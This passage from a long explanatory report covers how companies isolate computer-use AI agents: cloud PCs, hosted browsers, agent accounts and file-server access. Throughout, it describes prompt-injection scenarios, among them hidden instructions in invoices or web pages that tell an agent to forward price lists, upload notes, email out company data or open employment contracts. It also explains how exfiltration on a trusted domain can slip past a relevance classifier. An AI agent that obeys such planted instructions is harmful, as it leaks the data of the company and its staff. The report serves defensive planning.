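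The machines belong to the company's tenant, its own area in Microsoft's cloud. They are joined to the company's Entra directory and enrolled in Intune, so the IT department can apply the same kinds of rules to them as to employees' PCs. Microsoft's *Use Cloud PC pool for computer use runs (preview)* describes machines with Windows 11 Enterprise 24H2 and the Edge browser, on a network that Microsoft runs.

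In April 2026, an environment could have up to five pools, each growing automatically to at most ten machines, for a maximum of 50. A single pool that an administrator sets up in Intune could have up to 200. Microsoft said it would review the limits periodically, so a company should check the current figures before planning. When tasks have to wait for a machine, the pool's owner can see them in a queue.

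This version is easy to set up, which creates a risk. A builder who has never managed a PC can create machines that belong to the company's directory and have single sign-on (one login that opens many applications). Even with an empty Downloads folder, an agent can open the SharePoint sites that its account is allowed to use. Microsoft therefore tells builders to review its advice on securing machines. Administrators can turn Cloud PCs for computer use on or off for each environment.

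### What is released and what is still in preview

Microsoft offered the public preview of Windows 365 for Agents only in the United States. General availability followed in the week of 1 June 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's new* (2026). Conditional Access rules for agents arrived the same week. They check the Cloud PC an agent is using and block the agent if that PC doesn't meet their requirements.

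The platform is generally available, but some products and features that use it are not. Microsoft lists Project Opal, which carries out tasks for Microsoft 365 Copilot users, as part of its Frontier programme. It also lists the computer-use feature of Researcher, Copilot's research agent, which runs on Linux Cloud PCs.

Microsoft announced several additions at its Ignite conference on 17 November. *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026) said builders could use Windows 365 for Agents "today" in Copilot Studio's standard harness, the software around a model that runs its tools. The wording suggests the feature is ready for ordinary use, although the documentation still carried a preview warning in April.

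| Feature | Latest status |
|---|---|
| The Windows 365 for Agents platform | Generally available since June 2026 |
| Conditional Access based on the state of the Cloud PC | Released in June 2026 |
| Copilot Studio, standard harness | Available, according to Microsoft in November 2026 |
| Copilot Studio, Microsoft Copilot harness | Preview due to start in December 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry, a platform for AI developers | Preview due in early 2027 |
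| Access to on-premises applications | Preview |
| Persistent Cloud PCs for agents | Private preview in the Frontier programme |
| Limits from Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) inside a Cloud PC | Planned, according to Microsoft in June 2026 |

The feature in the last row would let a developer write one policy for both the cloud desktop and the containers on employees' PCs. Microsoft's *In development* also lists a planned set of recommended security settings for agents' machines. Without one, each IT department has to work out its own settings.

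Jeroen Burgerhout, an independent expert on Microsoft's device management, found that almost all the Ignite announcements in his area were in preview or private preview. In *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, he treats private previews as a sign of Microsoft's direction and advises against including them in a rollout plan (Burgerhout, 2026). This advice seems right for persistent Cloud PCs, because they change the service's main security property.

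### Persistent Cloud PCs

An employee's ordinary Cloud PC is persistent, so files, settings and open accounts are still there the next morning. For agents, Microsoft uses shared machines that it resets after each use. In its November announcement, the company said it would also support persistent Cloud PCs for autonomous agents that run long business processes.

Ordinary sessions can already last for days, so duration alone does not explain the need for a persistent machine. One would presumably help when an agent works for an hour every morning and is idle in between, or when a crash would otherwise erase its local work. It could also spare a clerk from entering a one-time code at the start of each session. Resetting after each session may not work at all for some old programs that keep their settings and data on the local disk.

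Microsoft bases part of its security case on resetting machines to a clean state, and sums it up as "No credentials persist, and no trust carries across workloads." A machine that keeps its contents cannot offer this in the same form. Microsoft could still delete the credentials after each task, but it does not explain in its announcement what a persistent machine would keep.

Suppose a supplier's invoice arrives on Monday with a hidden instruction to forward all price lists to an outside address. The agent downloads the invoice, enters the amount and happens to ignore the instruction. If the agent is using a machine from a pool, the downloaded copy disappears that night. A persistent machine keeps the copy in its Downloads folder, where the agent may open it again on Thursday while searching for another document, giving the attacker a second attempt without sending anything new.

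Malicious programs could also keep running until somebody notices them. Cookies from websites the agent used on Monday could still give access to those sites on Thursday. Incidental capture also becomes more likely as documents from old tasks collect on the desktop. Over time, the Cloud PC comes to resemble the employee's PC that the company wanted to keep the agent away from, although it holds only what the agent's own tasks have left behind.

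A company that joins the private preview can limit these problems by giving each business process its own persistent machine and keeping important documents in separate storage, so that it can rebuild the machine without losing them. Files and websites from outside the company are the most likely sources of planted instructions and bad downloads, so work that involves them is safer on an ordinary pool.

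### Rival cloud desktops

Other cloud providers offer agents a desktop through similar interfaces. Amazon WorkSpaces Applications, a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, streams Windows programs and desktops from AWS data centres. AWS's *Agent access MCP server* describes a tool server based on the same protocol that Microsoft uses. In the simpler case, the agent's software gets a streaming address from AWS and uses it to connect.

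If the machines belong to a company's Windows domain, an agent can't reach them with a streaming address alone. AWS also requires the agent's software to present a signed statement from the company's login system, in a standard format called SAML, and the session must use certificate-based authentication. The SAML requirement applies to people's sessions too.

Alibaba Cloud's AgentBay offers machine creation as a tool that the agent can call. Alibaba Cloud's *MCP Tools Overview* (2026) describes one tool that creates a sandbox and another that returns an address for reaching it, which expires after use. In Microsoft's API, the application makes the checkout call instead, and the agent receives its tools only once it has a machine. This makes it easier for a developer to stop a confused or manipulated agent from starting many machines, though an AgentBay developer could do much the same by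 withholding the creation tool from the model.

A common protocol makes it easier to move an agent between providers, but it does not determine what a provider does with the disk between sessions. Companies comparing these services should ask providers when they reset a machine, what the reset covers, and whether another customer's or department's agent can use the same machine afterwards.

AgentBay's sandboxes can be Windows or Linux desktops, mobile devices or browsers. The invoice agent needs a full desktop because its accounting client is a Windows program. Many other office tasks happen entirely on websites, so a remote browser may be enough for them.

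## What does a hosted browser keep away from the agent?

A hosted browser keeps the contents of the employee's PC away from the agent, including the open windows, the files on the disk, and the tabs, cookies and saved passwords in the employee's own browser. The hosted browser starts without the employee's logins and usually has no route into the company's internal network. But the agent can still receive company data through other tools, such as a connection to the employee's mailbox. A login can also stay active after the task that needed it has ended.

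### How a remote browser works

AWS's *Interact with web applications using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser* describes the design that most hosted browsers follow. AgentCore Browser lets developers give their agents a browser without running the machines themselves. An employee might, for example, ask such an agent to compare the delivery terms on five suppliers' websites.

1. The agent's software requests a session. The service starts a Chrome browser on a remote machine and provides two channels to it.
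2. Through the automation channel, the software sends commands, such as opening an address, clicking a button or taking a screenshot.
3. The remote browser loads the supplier's page and runs its code. The model receives screenshots of the page, as in the usual loop.
4. Through the live-view channel, the employee can watch the browser as a video stream and take control of it.
5. The session ends when the software stops it or its time runs out.

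Besides using screenshots, the agent can read a page's contents directly through the automation channel with Playwright, a common tool for automating browsers. This is often faster, but it can give the model text that an employee watching the stream doesn't see.

A hosted browser moves web traffic away from the company's own security equipment. The employee's PC receives only a video stream, so a web filter on that PC cannot block or log the sites the remote browser opens. The company has to rely on the rules the provider offers.

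### Compared with an agent in the employee's own browser

ChatGPT can work in the user's own browser or in a hosted one. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes a plugin that lets it work in the user's regular Chrome browser, including on sites where the user is already signed in. It can read an internal dashboard or fill out a form, and the user can review which websites it may access. The hosted version, called cloud browser, has its own cookies and sessions. According to *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it does not use the personal browser's open tabs, history, saved passwords, cookies, extensions or existing sign-ins.

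If one of the five suppliers shows contract prices only to signed-in customers, an agent in the employee's Chrome may see them immediately, while an agent in a fresh cloud browser sees the public price list until someone signs in. The difference also matters if an attacker hides an instruction on a supplier's page, which might direct the agent to open the employee's webmail. In the employee's Chrome, the inbox could open without a password unless the plugin's site permissions block it, while the fresh cloud browser would show a login page.

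An agent in a hosted browser has no access until someone grants it, which is a much safer starting point than a local browser, where someone has to take access away. In June 2026, according to OpenAI, users of Atlas, its browser for personal computers, had to change a "page visibility" setting to make sure ChatGPT could not see a particular page. Companies had little central control over this. OpenAI said Atlas had no block lists or allow lists of its own for administrators and did not send records to the company's compliance logs.

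### The hosted browser in Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio's hosted browser lets a builder try a computer-use agent without setting up a machine. The name is slightly misleading, because the agent gets a Windows machine with the Edge browser and the applications that come with Windows.

Microsoft's *Configure where computer use runs* explains that Microsoft manages the machine that runs the hosted browser. The machine is outside the customer's Entra directory, does not follow the customer's Intune policies, and does not support company resources or custom desktop applications. An agent could use it to collect delivery terms from public websites, but not to enter them into the company's internal ordering system. For internal sites, builders need another machine type, such as a Cloud PC pool.

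This machine has no single sign-on, so a manipulated agent cannot open the company's SharePoint sites without logging in separately. But the IT department cannot configure Edge there or restrict which programs run.

Builders can limit the agent to listed websites in the computer-use tool. According to Microsoft, the agent can still open other sites but cannot act on them. With only microsoft.com and Edge on the list, for example, the agent can open Bing from the search bar, but any attempt to use the page fails. The open page can still appear in a screenshot, so an instruction planted there could reach the model.

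Microsoft does not recommend the hosted browser for production, mainly because Microsoft may limit use when demand is high. Each user can have only one active session, and a second one fails. Microsoft says the same error message, "No machine able to run the automation has been found", appears when the user already has a session, demand is too high or Microsoft has an internal fault. An employee testing an agent can try again later, but a company can't rely on the hosted browser for a nightly job.

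The computer-use tool became generally available in May 2026, according to the independent analysis firm Directions on Microsoft (2026), but Microsoft's documentation still listed the hosted browser as a preview in June. Microsoft turned the browser on by default when the preview began in September 2025, at first for environments in the United States and in its early-release group, so companies may have had it without choosing it. Administrators can turn it off for the whole tenant in the Power Platform admin center, according to a Microsoft notice that itelio reproduces.

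### Researcher with Computer Use

Researcher is a Copilot agent that writes reports from web pages and a company's own documents. On 30 October 2025, Microsoft announced a version that can also operate a computer. According to the Copilot blog post *Introducing Researcher with Computer Use in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (gauravanand, 2025), Microsoft starts a temporary VM for the conversation when the model needs to click, fill in a form or run code. The VM can reach the web but has no connection to the company's intranet or the user's device.

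The system has five main parts:

- The orchestration service manages the exchange with the model. It sends the model's commands to the VM and returns the results.
- The visual browser runs inside the VM. It is a headless browser, which means that it has no window on a physical screen, but it can still produce screenshots. Researcher uses it for pages that need clicks, forms or a login.
- The text browser lets the model search and read web pages as text, which is faster. Microsoft lists it separately from the tools inside the VM, so it seems to run outside.
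- The terminal runs commands and code inside the VM. In one of Microsoft's tests, Researcher used it to download a World Bank dataset and filter it with a Python script.
- The network proxy is a checkpoint between the VM and the internet.

The VM hosts containers running Linux, according to a Microsoft description quoted in Topedia Blog's *Researcher Agent with Computer Use* (2025). If the browser runs in one of these containers, a malicious page would have to break out of the container and then out of the VM to reach other machines.

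The user sees the screenshots and terminal output as Researcher works, and can take control through screen sharing, for instance to log in. Researcher is supposed to ask for confirmation before any action. When the session ends, Microsoft discards the VM and any intermediate files on it.

Administrators decide which employees can use the feature and which websites the VM can visit. They can allow all websites, only those on a list, or all except those on a list, according to Microsoft's *Researcher with Computer Use admin configuration*. The feature was still in the Frontier programme in June 2026, and a copy of its roadmap entry from that month, Microsoft's *Computer Use in Researcher* (2025), listed it as "In development".

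### The classifier proxy

Researcher has to visit sites that nobody has thought to put on a list. Microsoft therefore adds a safety classifier, a program that sorts requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The classifier examines every page that the visual browser tries to open and every outside connection from the terminal. It has three jobs:

- Check whether the domain is safe.
- Check whether the request is relevant to what the user originally wanted.
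- Identify the type of content, such as text, an image or binary data (for example, a program file).

The relevance check could stop a request even to a site with a good reputation. Suppose an employee asks an agent for a report on the market for electric bicycles, and a blog post the agent reads contains a hidden instruction to upload the agent's notes to a file-sharing service. The service may be well known and free of malware, but the classifier should block the upload because it has nothing to do with the report.

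A more careful attacker could use the bicycle site itself. The hidden instruction might tell the agent to open a second page on the same site and include a customer's name in the web address, which would send the name to the site's owner. A classifier could learn to spot this too, but it is much harder to tell apart from normal browsing because the domain looks safe, the subject matches the task, and the request is ordinary text. An administrator's list of permitted sites would stop the attack only if the bicycle site was not on it.

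It is also unclear whether the proxy covers the text browser. Microsoft says the classifier inspects every network operation "in the sandbox environment", and the text browser seems to be outside the sandbox, though Microsoft may well check its requests in another way. This is an important question to ask Microsoft if a company wants to know how much of Researcher's web access passes through the proxy.

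### What changes when a user turns on Work data

By default, Researcher cannot use the company's data when computer use is on. To change this, an administrator must permit access and the user must then turn on "Work" in the Sources menu. Users can limit Researcher to the sources that a task requires.

With Work off, the model has the user's request, anything the user adds to it, and what it finds on the web. Turning Work on also lets it use emails, meetings, chats and files, which the orchestration service can retrieve through Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to read a company's Microsoft 365 data. The VM is cut off from the intranet in either case.

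Isolating the VM therefore doesn't keep company data out of it, because the model that reads email through Microsoft Graph also writes the search terms, form entries and scripts used in the VM. If an employee asks Researcher to prepare for a customer meeting, the model might read in an email that the customer is about to close a factory. It could then search the web for the customer's name and "factory closure", which would disclose confidential information to the search engine without any attack taking place.

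Prompt injection makes this worse, because a web page could contain instructions to find particular emails and send their contents to an outside site. The model would have no emails to send with Work off, unless the user had supplied them some other way. If Work is on, the company depends on the model ignoring the instructions, the user refusing to confirm the action, or the proxy blocking the request.

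Microsoft says Work is off by default because company data could reach the model "via the sandboxed execution environment". But Microsoft's user instructions list turning on Work as the third step, directly before entering a prompt, without a warning. Many employees will probably follow that step even for a report that needs only public information. A company that wants Researcher mainly for public research should keep the administrator's setting off, because the default doesn't protect users who turn Work on.

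### Design claims without published tests

Microsoft's announcement reports results from two benchmarks, both measuring research quality. The new version did 44% better than the existing Researcher on BrowseComp, which tests whether an agent can find facts scattered across many web pages, and 6% better on GAIA, a broader test of reasoning with real-world data. The announcement gives no results for the security features, so the following statements are claims about the design.

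| Microsoft's claim | A test that would support it |
|---|---|
| The VM is fully isolated from the intranet and the user's device | Attempts to reach both from inside the VM |
| No user credentials persist in the VM or move into or out of it | A search for passwords and cookies after a user has logged in and ended the session |
| The VM is temporary, and its data does not persist for long-term use | An examination of what remains after the session, and for how long |
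| The classifier helps prevent prompt injection | The share of attacks it blocks, and the share of harmless requests it blocks by mistake |

The first claim is plausible even without a published test, because cloud providers routinely separate VMs from customers' networks. A customer can do a basic check by asking Researcher to open an intranet page.

The second claim needs a narrower reading, because a user who logs in during a takeover types a password into a browser inside the VM. Microsoft presumably means that it doesn't copy saved passwords or existing logins into the VM.

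Published figures matter most for the classifier, because its decisions depend on judgement and attackers can keep rewording their instructions. Without figures, a company can't tell whether the classifier stops nearly all attacks or only clumsy ones, and should plan as if some will get through.

Independent accounts don't settle these questions either. In November 2025, Topedia Blog tested whether Researcher could summarise three websites. Several runs crashed, some after about 30 minutes of work, before a shorter prompt succeeded. The test didn't check whether anything could escape from the VM.

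### OpenAI's cloud browser

OpenAI's current remote browser is part of ChatGPT Work, the mode for longer tasks on its paid plans other than Go. It replaces ChatGPT's earlier agent mode, which combined a remote browser with a terminal, much as Researcher does. The earlier mode is no longer available, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*.

When the cloud browser launched in July 2026, it worked only on public pages. OpenAI said the browser would not accept credentials, sign in to websites or complete payments, and that a task would stop if a site required any of these. These limits kept the agent out of users' accounts, but they also ruled out much of the work people want an agent to do. In August, OpenAI added sign-ins through a form that passes the password to the browser without showing it to the model.

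A login now persists for future tasks until it expires or the user clears the site's data. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, some sign-ins failed, but the reviewer signed in to two websites from an iPhone and could then use both from a Mac, because the session was on OpenAI's machine. A cloud browser that starts empty can therefore accumulate logins over a few months, and an attacker could try to use any of them through a hidden instruction in a later task.

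OpenAI's main defence is permission for each website. By default, ChatGPT asks before it visits a new site. Users can instead let ChatGPT review addresses and stop only for those that seem unsafe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. They can also block individual sites. Permission to visit a site is separate from approval for an important action there, such as confirming a booking.

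The agent can also get information from outside the browser. ChatGPT can combine its cloud browser with connected apps, and one of OpenAI's examples is tracking a package with details from a connected email account. The agent has access to email in this example even though the cloud browser contains none. As with Researcher's Work setting, a company has to check the agent's other tools as well as its browser.

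OpenAI also signs the cloud browser's requests cryptographically. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains how a website or firewall can verify that a visit came from ChatGPT. A company could use this to recognise ChatGPT's visits to its own public websites and decide whether to allow them, but the signature does not identify the employee who started the task.

### Amazon's browser for developers

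With AgentCore Browser, the company building the agent makes many of the choices that OpenAI makes for its users. AWS describes the browser's environment as containerised. According to AWS's *Session management* page, from the September 2025 preview, each session also runs in its own micro-VM with separate memory, processor resources and files. After the session, AWS destroys the micro-VM and clears its memory. AWS claims this eliminates "any risk" of data leaking between sessions, which no isolation technology can guarantee. The same page lists a 30-day retention period for session data but doesn't define "session data", so customers would need to ask what AWS keeps.

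A session lasts 15 minutes unless the developer sets a different limit, up to eight hours. Logins are normally lost when the session ends. In February 2026, AWS added browser profiles that can keep them (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now supports browser profiles*, 2026). A profile stores cookies and local storage, a larger store of website data in the browser. A new session that loads the profile is already signed in, and several sessions can use one profile at the same time.

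AWS saves a profile only when the developer's software sends a command to do so, according to AWS's *Using browser profiles*. Each save replaces the profile's earlier contents. A cautious developer could save the profile once, right after the login and before the agent visits any other site, then use it only in read-only mode. Saving after every task would also keep new logins and any other data stored by the sites the agent had just visited. AWS warns that profiles may contain sensitive data and tells customers to restrict who can use them.

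Recording is optional, and recordings are saved in the customer's own storage. They include page changes, clicks, form entries, error messages and network requests, according to AWS's *Session Recording and Replay*. This gives investigators much more to work with than a wiped machine would. But a recording may contain customer data, so the company needs to protect it like any other sensitive record.

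Developers can also set rules for the browser. AWS's *Using browser enterprise policies* describes managed policies, which apply to every session of a custom browser and can't be overridden by a session. Its example turns off autofill and password saving. AWS's *Artificial Intelligence* blog shows how to restrict agents to approved domains with a separate firewall, but calls this only a first layer of defence.

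| | OpenAI's cloud browser | Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation unit | "A separate computer in the cloud"; OpenAI does not specify the type | One micro-VM per session |
| Session length | No published maximum; tasks continue while the user is away | 15 minutes by default, eight hours at most |
| Saved logins | Kept until they expire or the user clears them | Kept only if the developer saves a profile |
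| Recording | Progress appears in the conversation | Optional detailed recording in the customer's storage |
| Network rules | Permission for each website, which the user can change | Browser policies and a firewall that the customer sets up |

Since September 2025, AgentCore Browser has also been able to connect to databases and internal services on a customer's private AWS network (AWS, 2025). Microsoft rules this out for both of its hosted browsers. With this connection, an agent can use an internal ordering system without running on an employee's PC. It still can't reach the employee's screen and files, but a hidden instruction on a supplier's website could now direct it to the ordering system. The account it uses would largely determine what it could do there.

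## Whose account does the isolated agent use, and what can it open?

An isolated agent can open whatever its account can open. If its Cloud PC signs in with a finance manager's account, the agent can reach her mailbox, her OneDrive folder and every SharePoint site she belongs to, often without entering a password. This is true even though none of her files are on the Cloud PC's disk and none of her windows are on its screen. Microsoft supports both this setup and giving the agent its own account, which has only the rights the company gives it.

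### Three kinds of session

When the agent application makes the checkout call, it determines whose account the Cloud PC uses. Microsoft's June 2026 documentation lists three kinds of session, which differ in the identifiers the application sends.

| Kind of session | What the application sends | What the agent can open |
|---|---|---|
| HumanUser (the default) | The ID of a user in the company's directory | Whatever that user can open |
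| Agentic | A token that identifies the agent, and the ID of the agent's own user account | Whatever the company has opened to that account |
| Local | Neither | Programs and files on the Cloud PC, and websites that need no company login |

"Default" probably means that HumanUser is the standard choice, not the automatic one, because an application that sends neither identifier gets a Local session. Agentic sessions took more effort in June, since a company had to email Microsoft to have its tenant set up for them. A developer in a hurry therefore had a practical reason to use an employee's account.

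This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's *Identity security* page, where Microsoft says that agents "never reuse or impersonate user credentials" and that only agent identities can start sessions. That page may describe the design Microsoft recommends, while the checkout call still accepts the older one. It may also be literally true that a HumanUser session never handles the employee's password, but the agent would still have the employee's rights.

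It is unclear whether HumanUser is still the default in December 2026. When Microsoft released the service in June, it described agents with their own user accounts (agent users) checking out and signing in to Cloud PCs. The improvements for agents that Microsoft announced in November do not include a new default. A company can check which account its own agent uses by running a test session and looking in the Entra sign-in logs.

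A Local session suits work that needs no company account, such as collecting delivery terms from public websites. It could also run an old accounting client that has its own login. But it is a poor choice for opening untrusted files, because it runs under a system account, which usually has extensive rights on the machine.

### Single sign-on in Copilot Studio

When a Copilot Studio agent needs a machine from a Cloud PC pool, Copilot Studio opens a remote desktop session on it and signs in to Windows with an Entra account. The builder never sees a Windows login screen, so it is easy to overlook which account the agent uses. An administrator must first permit this sign-in and hide the consent prompt on the pool's machines. Edge and the Microsoft 365 applications can then use the Windows sign-in, so SharePoint opens without another password.

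In April 2026, Microsoft required the signed-in account to be the one that owns the computer-use connection, which is the stored link between the agent and the machine. This presumably stops builders from running an agent under a colleague's account, but it doesn't stop them from using their own.

Suppose the finance manager builds the invoice agent herself. She will probably use the account she is already signed in with, which can also open payroll files and the budget for next year's redundancies. If she lets her team give the agent tasks while it keeps using her account, a junior clerk could ask it to summarize the payroll folder. SharePoint would allow this because the request would come from the manager's account.

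The pool's "User" permission lets someone run agents on it, and its "Co-owner" permission also lets them edit, share or delete it. Neither permission limits what the signed-in account can open.

Because of single sign-on, Microsoft tells builders to configure access control as well as secure the machine. In the computer-use tool, they do this by listing the websites and applications where the agent may act, as with the hosted browser. The invoice agent's list might contain the accounting client and two supplier portals. If a planted instruction sent the agent to SharePoint, it could not click or type there.

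The list is useful, but it doesn't reduce the account's rights. If someone later adds the company's SharePoint address because the agent needs one price list, the agent can work in every SharePoint site the manager can access. Having a separate Entra user with few rights own the connection is safer and still follows Microsoft's rule.

### An account that belongs to the agent

Microsoft also has directory accounts made for agents in Microsoft Entra Agent ID, which it lists as generally available. Microsoft describes the agent identity as the primary account an agent uses to authenticate to other systems. For the many systems that accept only users, a company can give the agent a second account, which Microsoft calls the agent's user account or agent user. An Agentic session on a Cloud PC uses both accounts.

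An agent user differs from an employee's account in several ways, according to Microsoft:

- It cannot have a password or a passkey. It can sign in only with a token issued to its agent identity.
- It belongs to exactly one agent identity, and nobody can reassign it to another.
- It can have a mailbox, licences and group memberships, as an employee can.
- It cannot hold privileged administrator roles or join the groups that confer them.

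When an agent has no password, a fake login page can't collect one. The weak point is instead the software that runs the agent, because anyone who can impersonate it can obtain the agent's tokens. For production systems, Microsoft recommends federated credentials, which let the software prove its identity through another trusted system instead of a stored secret.

Binding the session's tokens to the Cloud PC makes stolen copies useless on other machines. It doesn't help if a hidden instruction misleads the agent, because the agent is then using a valid token on the right machine.

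The company assigns the agent's rights separately from any employee's. According to Microsoft, administrators can also use Conditional Access to block an agent from particular resources. The easiest way to grant access to files is through a group, but dynamic groups need some care because Entra selects their members by rule. If a rule includes every user whose department is Finance, and someone enters "Finance" as the department on the agent's account, the agent could receive all of the department's access without anyone approving it.

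Companies also need to decide who may create these accounts. Every agent identity comes from a template called a blueprint. *Microsoft to Allow Users to Create Agent Blueprints* (Redmond, 2026) reported in October that administrators would soon get a setting for whether ordinary users can create blueprints, and that it would be on by default. The damage is limited because a new blueprint cannot create agent users until someone grants it permission. An IT department that wants to approve every agent should still turn the setting off.

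### Whose name is in the log?

If the agent works in a session under the finance manager's account, SharePoint logs her name for everything the agent opens. With an agent user, the employee who made the request and the agent that carried it out have different names in the logs. However, the Microsoft Graph activity logs, which record programs' requests for Microsoft 365 data, list an agent user simply as a user. To check whether an ID belongs to a person or an agent, Microsoft tells administrators to match it against the Entra sign-in logs. A company that expects to investigate agents should prepare this search in advance.

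### From a Cloud PC to a contracts folder

Many companies keep important files on servers in their own buildings. In June 2026, Microsoft said it planned to give cloud-only agent accounts access to on-premises applications, and it released a preview in November. Thomas Marcussen's *Windows 365 for Agents: On-Premises App Access* (2026) explains the feature using the example of a file share full of contracts.

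Suppose the invoice agent has to check each invoice against the price in the supplier's contract. The contracts are in a shared folder on a file server. The server belongs to Active Directory, Microsoft's directory for on-premises networks, and the agent has no account there. The agent needs a network route to the server and permission to open the folder, and it gets them separately.

1. **Sign-in.** The agent user signs in to the Cloud PC. Entra gives the session a general ticket, which Windows can later use to request tickets for particular servers.
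2. **Network route.** A program on the Cloud PC, the Global Secure Access client, sends traffic for the file server through a Microsoft service called Entra Private Access. The traffic arrives at a connector, a program that the company has installed in its data centre, which passes it to the server. The Cloud PC needs no VPN.
3. **Server ticket.** Windows asks Entra for a ticket to the file server. This uses Kerberos, a protocol in which a trusted service vouches for a user with an encrypted ticket. On an ordinary office network, a domain controller in the building would issue the ticket.
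4. **Group membership.** Entra includes the identification numbers of the agent's on-premises groups in the ticket.
5. **Access list.** The file server decrypts the ticket with its own key and compares the groups with the folder's existing access list. If one of them has read access, the contract opens.

The file server's software doesn't need to change for this. Employees could already open file shares in much the same way, as Microsoft's *Use Kerberos for single sign-on (SSO) to your resources* describes, but their accounts had to be synchronised from Active Directory. Now an agent with a cloud-only account can belong to a group that the server already accepts. Microsoft's *Govern on-premises Active Directory Domain Services based apps (Kerberos)* explains how administrators can transfer control of such a group to Entra and manage its members there.

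To use the preview, a company also needs access to another preview, which lets cloud-only accounts use Entra's Kerberos tickets. Microsoft's method for installing the network client on a pool is in preview too. Marcussen recommends keeping the setting that withholds a Cloud PC if the client fails to install. Otherwise, an agent could receive a machine with no route to the server, which would look like a permissions problem.

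### How one group opens the whole folder

The network route leads to the server but doesn't control access to individual folders on it. The access list in step 5 therefore determines which contracts the agent can open, and that list may be many years old.

In this example, the company once gave its Finance group permission to read and change everything in the contracts folder, and the subfolders inherited that permission. An administrator can add the invoice agent to Finance to get it working by Friday, or create a new group for the agent with read access to supplier contracts only.

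| Subfolder | Agent in the Finance group | Agent in the new group |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier contracts | Read and change | Read |
| Customer contracts | Read and change | No access |
| Employment contracts | Read and change | No access |
| Company acquisitions | Read and change | No access |

Both versions pass a test in which the agent looks up a supplier's price, so the administrator won't notice the difference unless someone also tests what the agent should not be able to do. If the agent's account is in the Finance group, a hidden instruction on an invoice could direct the agent to the employment contracts, and the server would let it open them. The agent could also overwrite a contract by mistake. Members of the Finance group can probably open other folders too, such as budgets and bank statements.

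The new group works only if no other entry lets the agent in. Old servers often have folders open to every signed-in user. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (2025) points out the same weakness for agents' local accounts on PCs, and it probably applies to agent users on a file server too. The administrator should test this by asking the agent to open an employment contract. The test has to go through the agent because Microsoft restricts people from signing in as an agent user.

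Removing the agent from a group may not take effect immediately. A Kerberos ticket lists the groups the agent belonged to when Entra issued it, and the server can accept the ticket until it expires. In an emergency, administrators should end the agent's session as well as remove it from the group.

### When a person logs in for the agent

A supplier's ordering portal usually has its own logins and accepts neither the employee's Entra account nor the agent's. A person can then take over the Cloud PC and log in, as Help Net Security describes. If the application stops requesting screenshots during the login, the password never reaches the model.

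The agent doesn't need the password, because the browser keeps the portal's cookie after the clerk returns control. When the agent clicks "Orders", the portal cannot detect that the clerk is no longer at the keyboard.

The agent can now do anything the portal lets the clerk do without re-entering the password, which might include placing an order or changing the delivery address. The portal will record all of it under the clerk's name. Even if the company has set up an agent user with narrow rights and clear log entries, one takeover gives the agent an employee's rights on that site.

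The login can also open more than the clerk intended. Suppose the portal emails a one-time code, and the clerk opens her Microsoft 365 mailbox in the Cloud PC's browser to read it. That login may also open SharePoint and Teams. She should read the code on her phone instead.

Some websites also let a signed-in user create an access key or invite another user. A manipulated agent could do either in seconds, and an attacker could use the new access long after the Cloud PC is clean. Many sites ask for the password again before such changes, which helps, but a company cannot count on it.

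The best precaution is a separate portal account for the agent, for example one that can view orders but not place them. If the supplier offers only one kind of account, the clerk should log in just before the step that needs it and sign out immediately afterwards, because just closing the tab usually leaves the cookie in the browser. She should also not let the browser save the password.

### The employee's rights or the agent's own?

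Delegated rights, where the agent works with an employee's access, are popular mainly because they are convenient. The employee's account already has access to the right applications, so IT staff don't have to create groups or assign licences. When the employee moves to another department, the agent's access changes with hers.

There is a good security argument for running an agent with the rights of the employee using it. Suppose a company builds one agent to answer every employee's questions about contracts. If the agent has its own account, that account needs access to any contract that anyone might legitimately ask about. A junior employee could then ask for a summary of an acquisition contract that she can't open herself, and only the agent's own checks would stop her from getting it. If the agent worked with her rights, the file server would block the request.

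An employee's rights cover her whole job and often parts of her previous jobs. When an agent uses a programming interface, a company can often choose to give it only some of these rights, such as reading the calendar. Windows sign-in has no such option. It gives a computer-use agent the employee's whole account, so the company has to use the list of permitted sites and applications to limit what the agent can open.

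The case for separate rights is based on least privilege, the principle that an account should have only the access its task requires. An agent that can read only supplier contracts cannot disclose an employment contract, even if a hidden instruction tells it to. Separate accounts also let a company block one agent without locking out an employee. Help Net Security cites a Cloud Security Alliance report that calls for the same rigour and traceability for agents as for human users, because agents make decisions that affect the business.

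A separate account does not guarantee least privilege, as the Finance group shows. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, written from a vendor's point of view, describes how agents usually end up with too much access. A team borrows an existing account or access key for a trial, the trial becomes part of daily work, and the original access stays in place. Some agents inherit their creator's permissions and keep running after that person changes jobs. In the vendor's survey of 800 IT leaders in Britain and the United States, 83% said their organisations had more non-human identities than employees, but only 21% had controls to govern them. The vendor has an interest in such numbers, and "non-human identities" includes ordinary service accounts as well as AI agents. Still, older kinds of automation have followed the same pattern.

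ITPro recommends giving every agent a named owner and an expiry date. The expiry date is especially useful for the invoice agent, because people rarely check a nightly job that works. If the agent's access to the contracts folder ends after six months unless the owner renews it, someone has to look at the group again.

A separate account is clearly better for a job like this one, with a fixed scope and nobody watching. Delegated rights are easier to justify when an employee asks for a single task in her own files, watches the agent work, and keeps the list of permitted sites short. The agent that answers everyone's questions is the hardest case. It should read files with each employee's own rights where the product supports this, because one account with access to every contract would be a tempting target and hard to restrict.

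## What does the agent still see, and who receives its screenshots?

An isolated agent still sees everything on its own screen, and it needs some of that to do its job. The machine sends each screenshot to the service that runs the agent and to the model, and a copy usually ends up in a log that several employees can open. Using a separate machine keeps the employee's chats and browser tabs out of these images, but not the customer and supplier records that the agent opens for its work.

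### Incidental capture and task data

Task data is the information an agent must see to do its task, and no form of isolation can remove it. For an agent that copies invoices, this includes the supplier's name, the amount and often a bank account number. Isolation can remove most of the incidental capture from the employee's own screen, but the business application itself also shows some information the task doesn't require.

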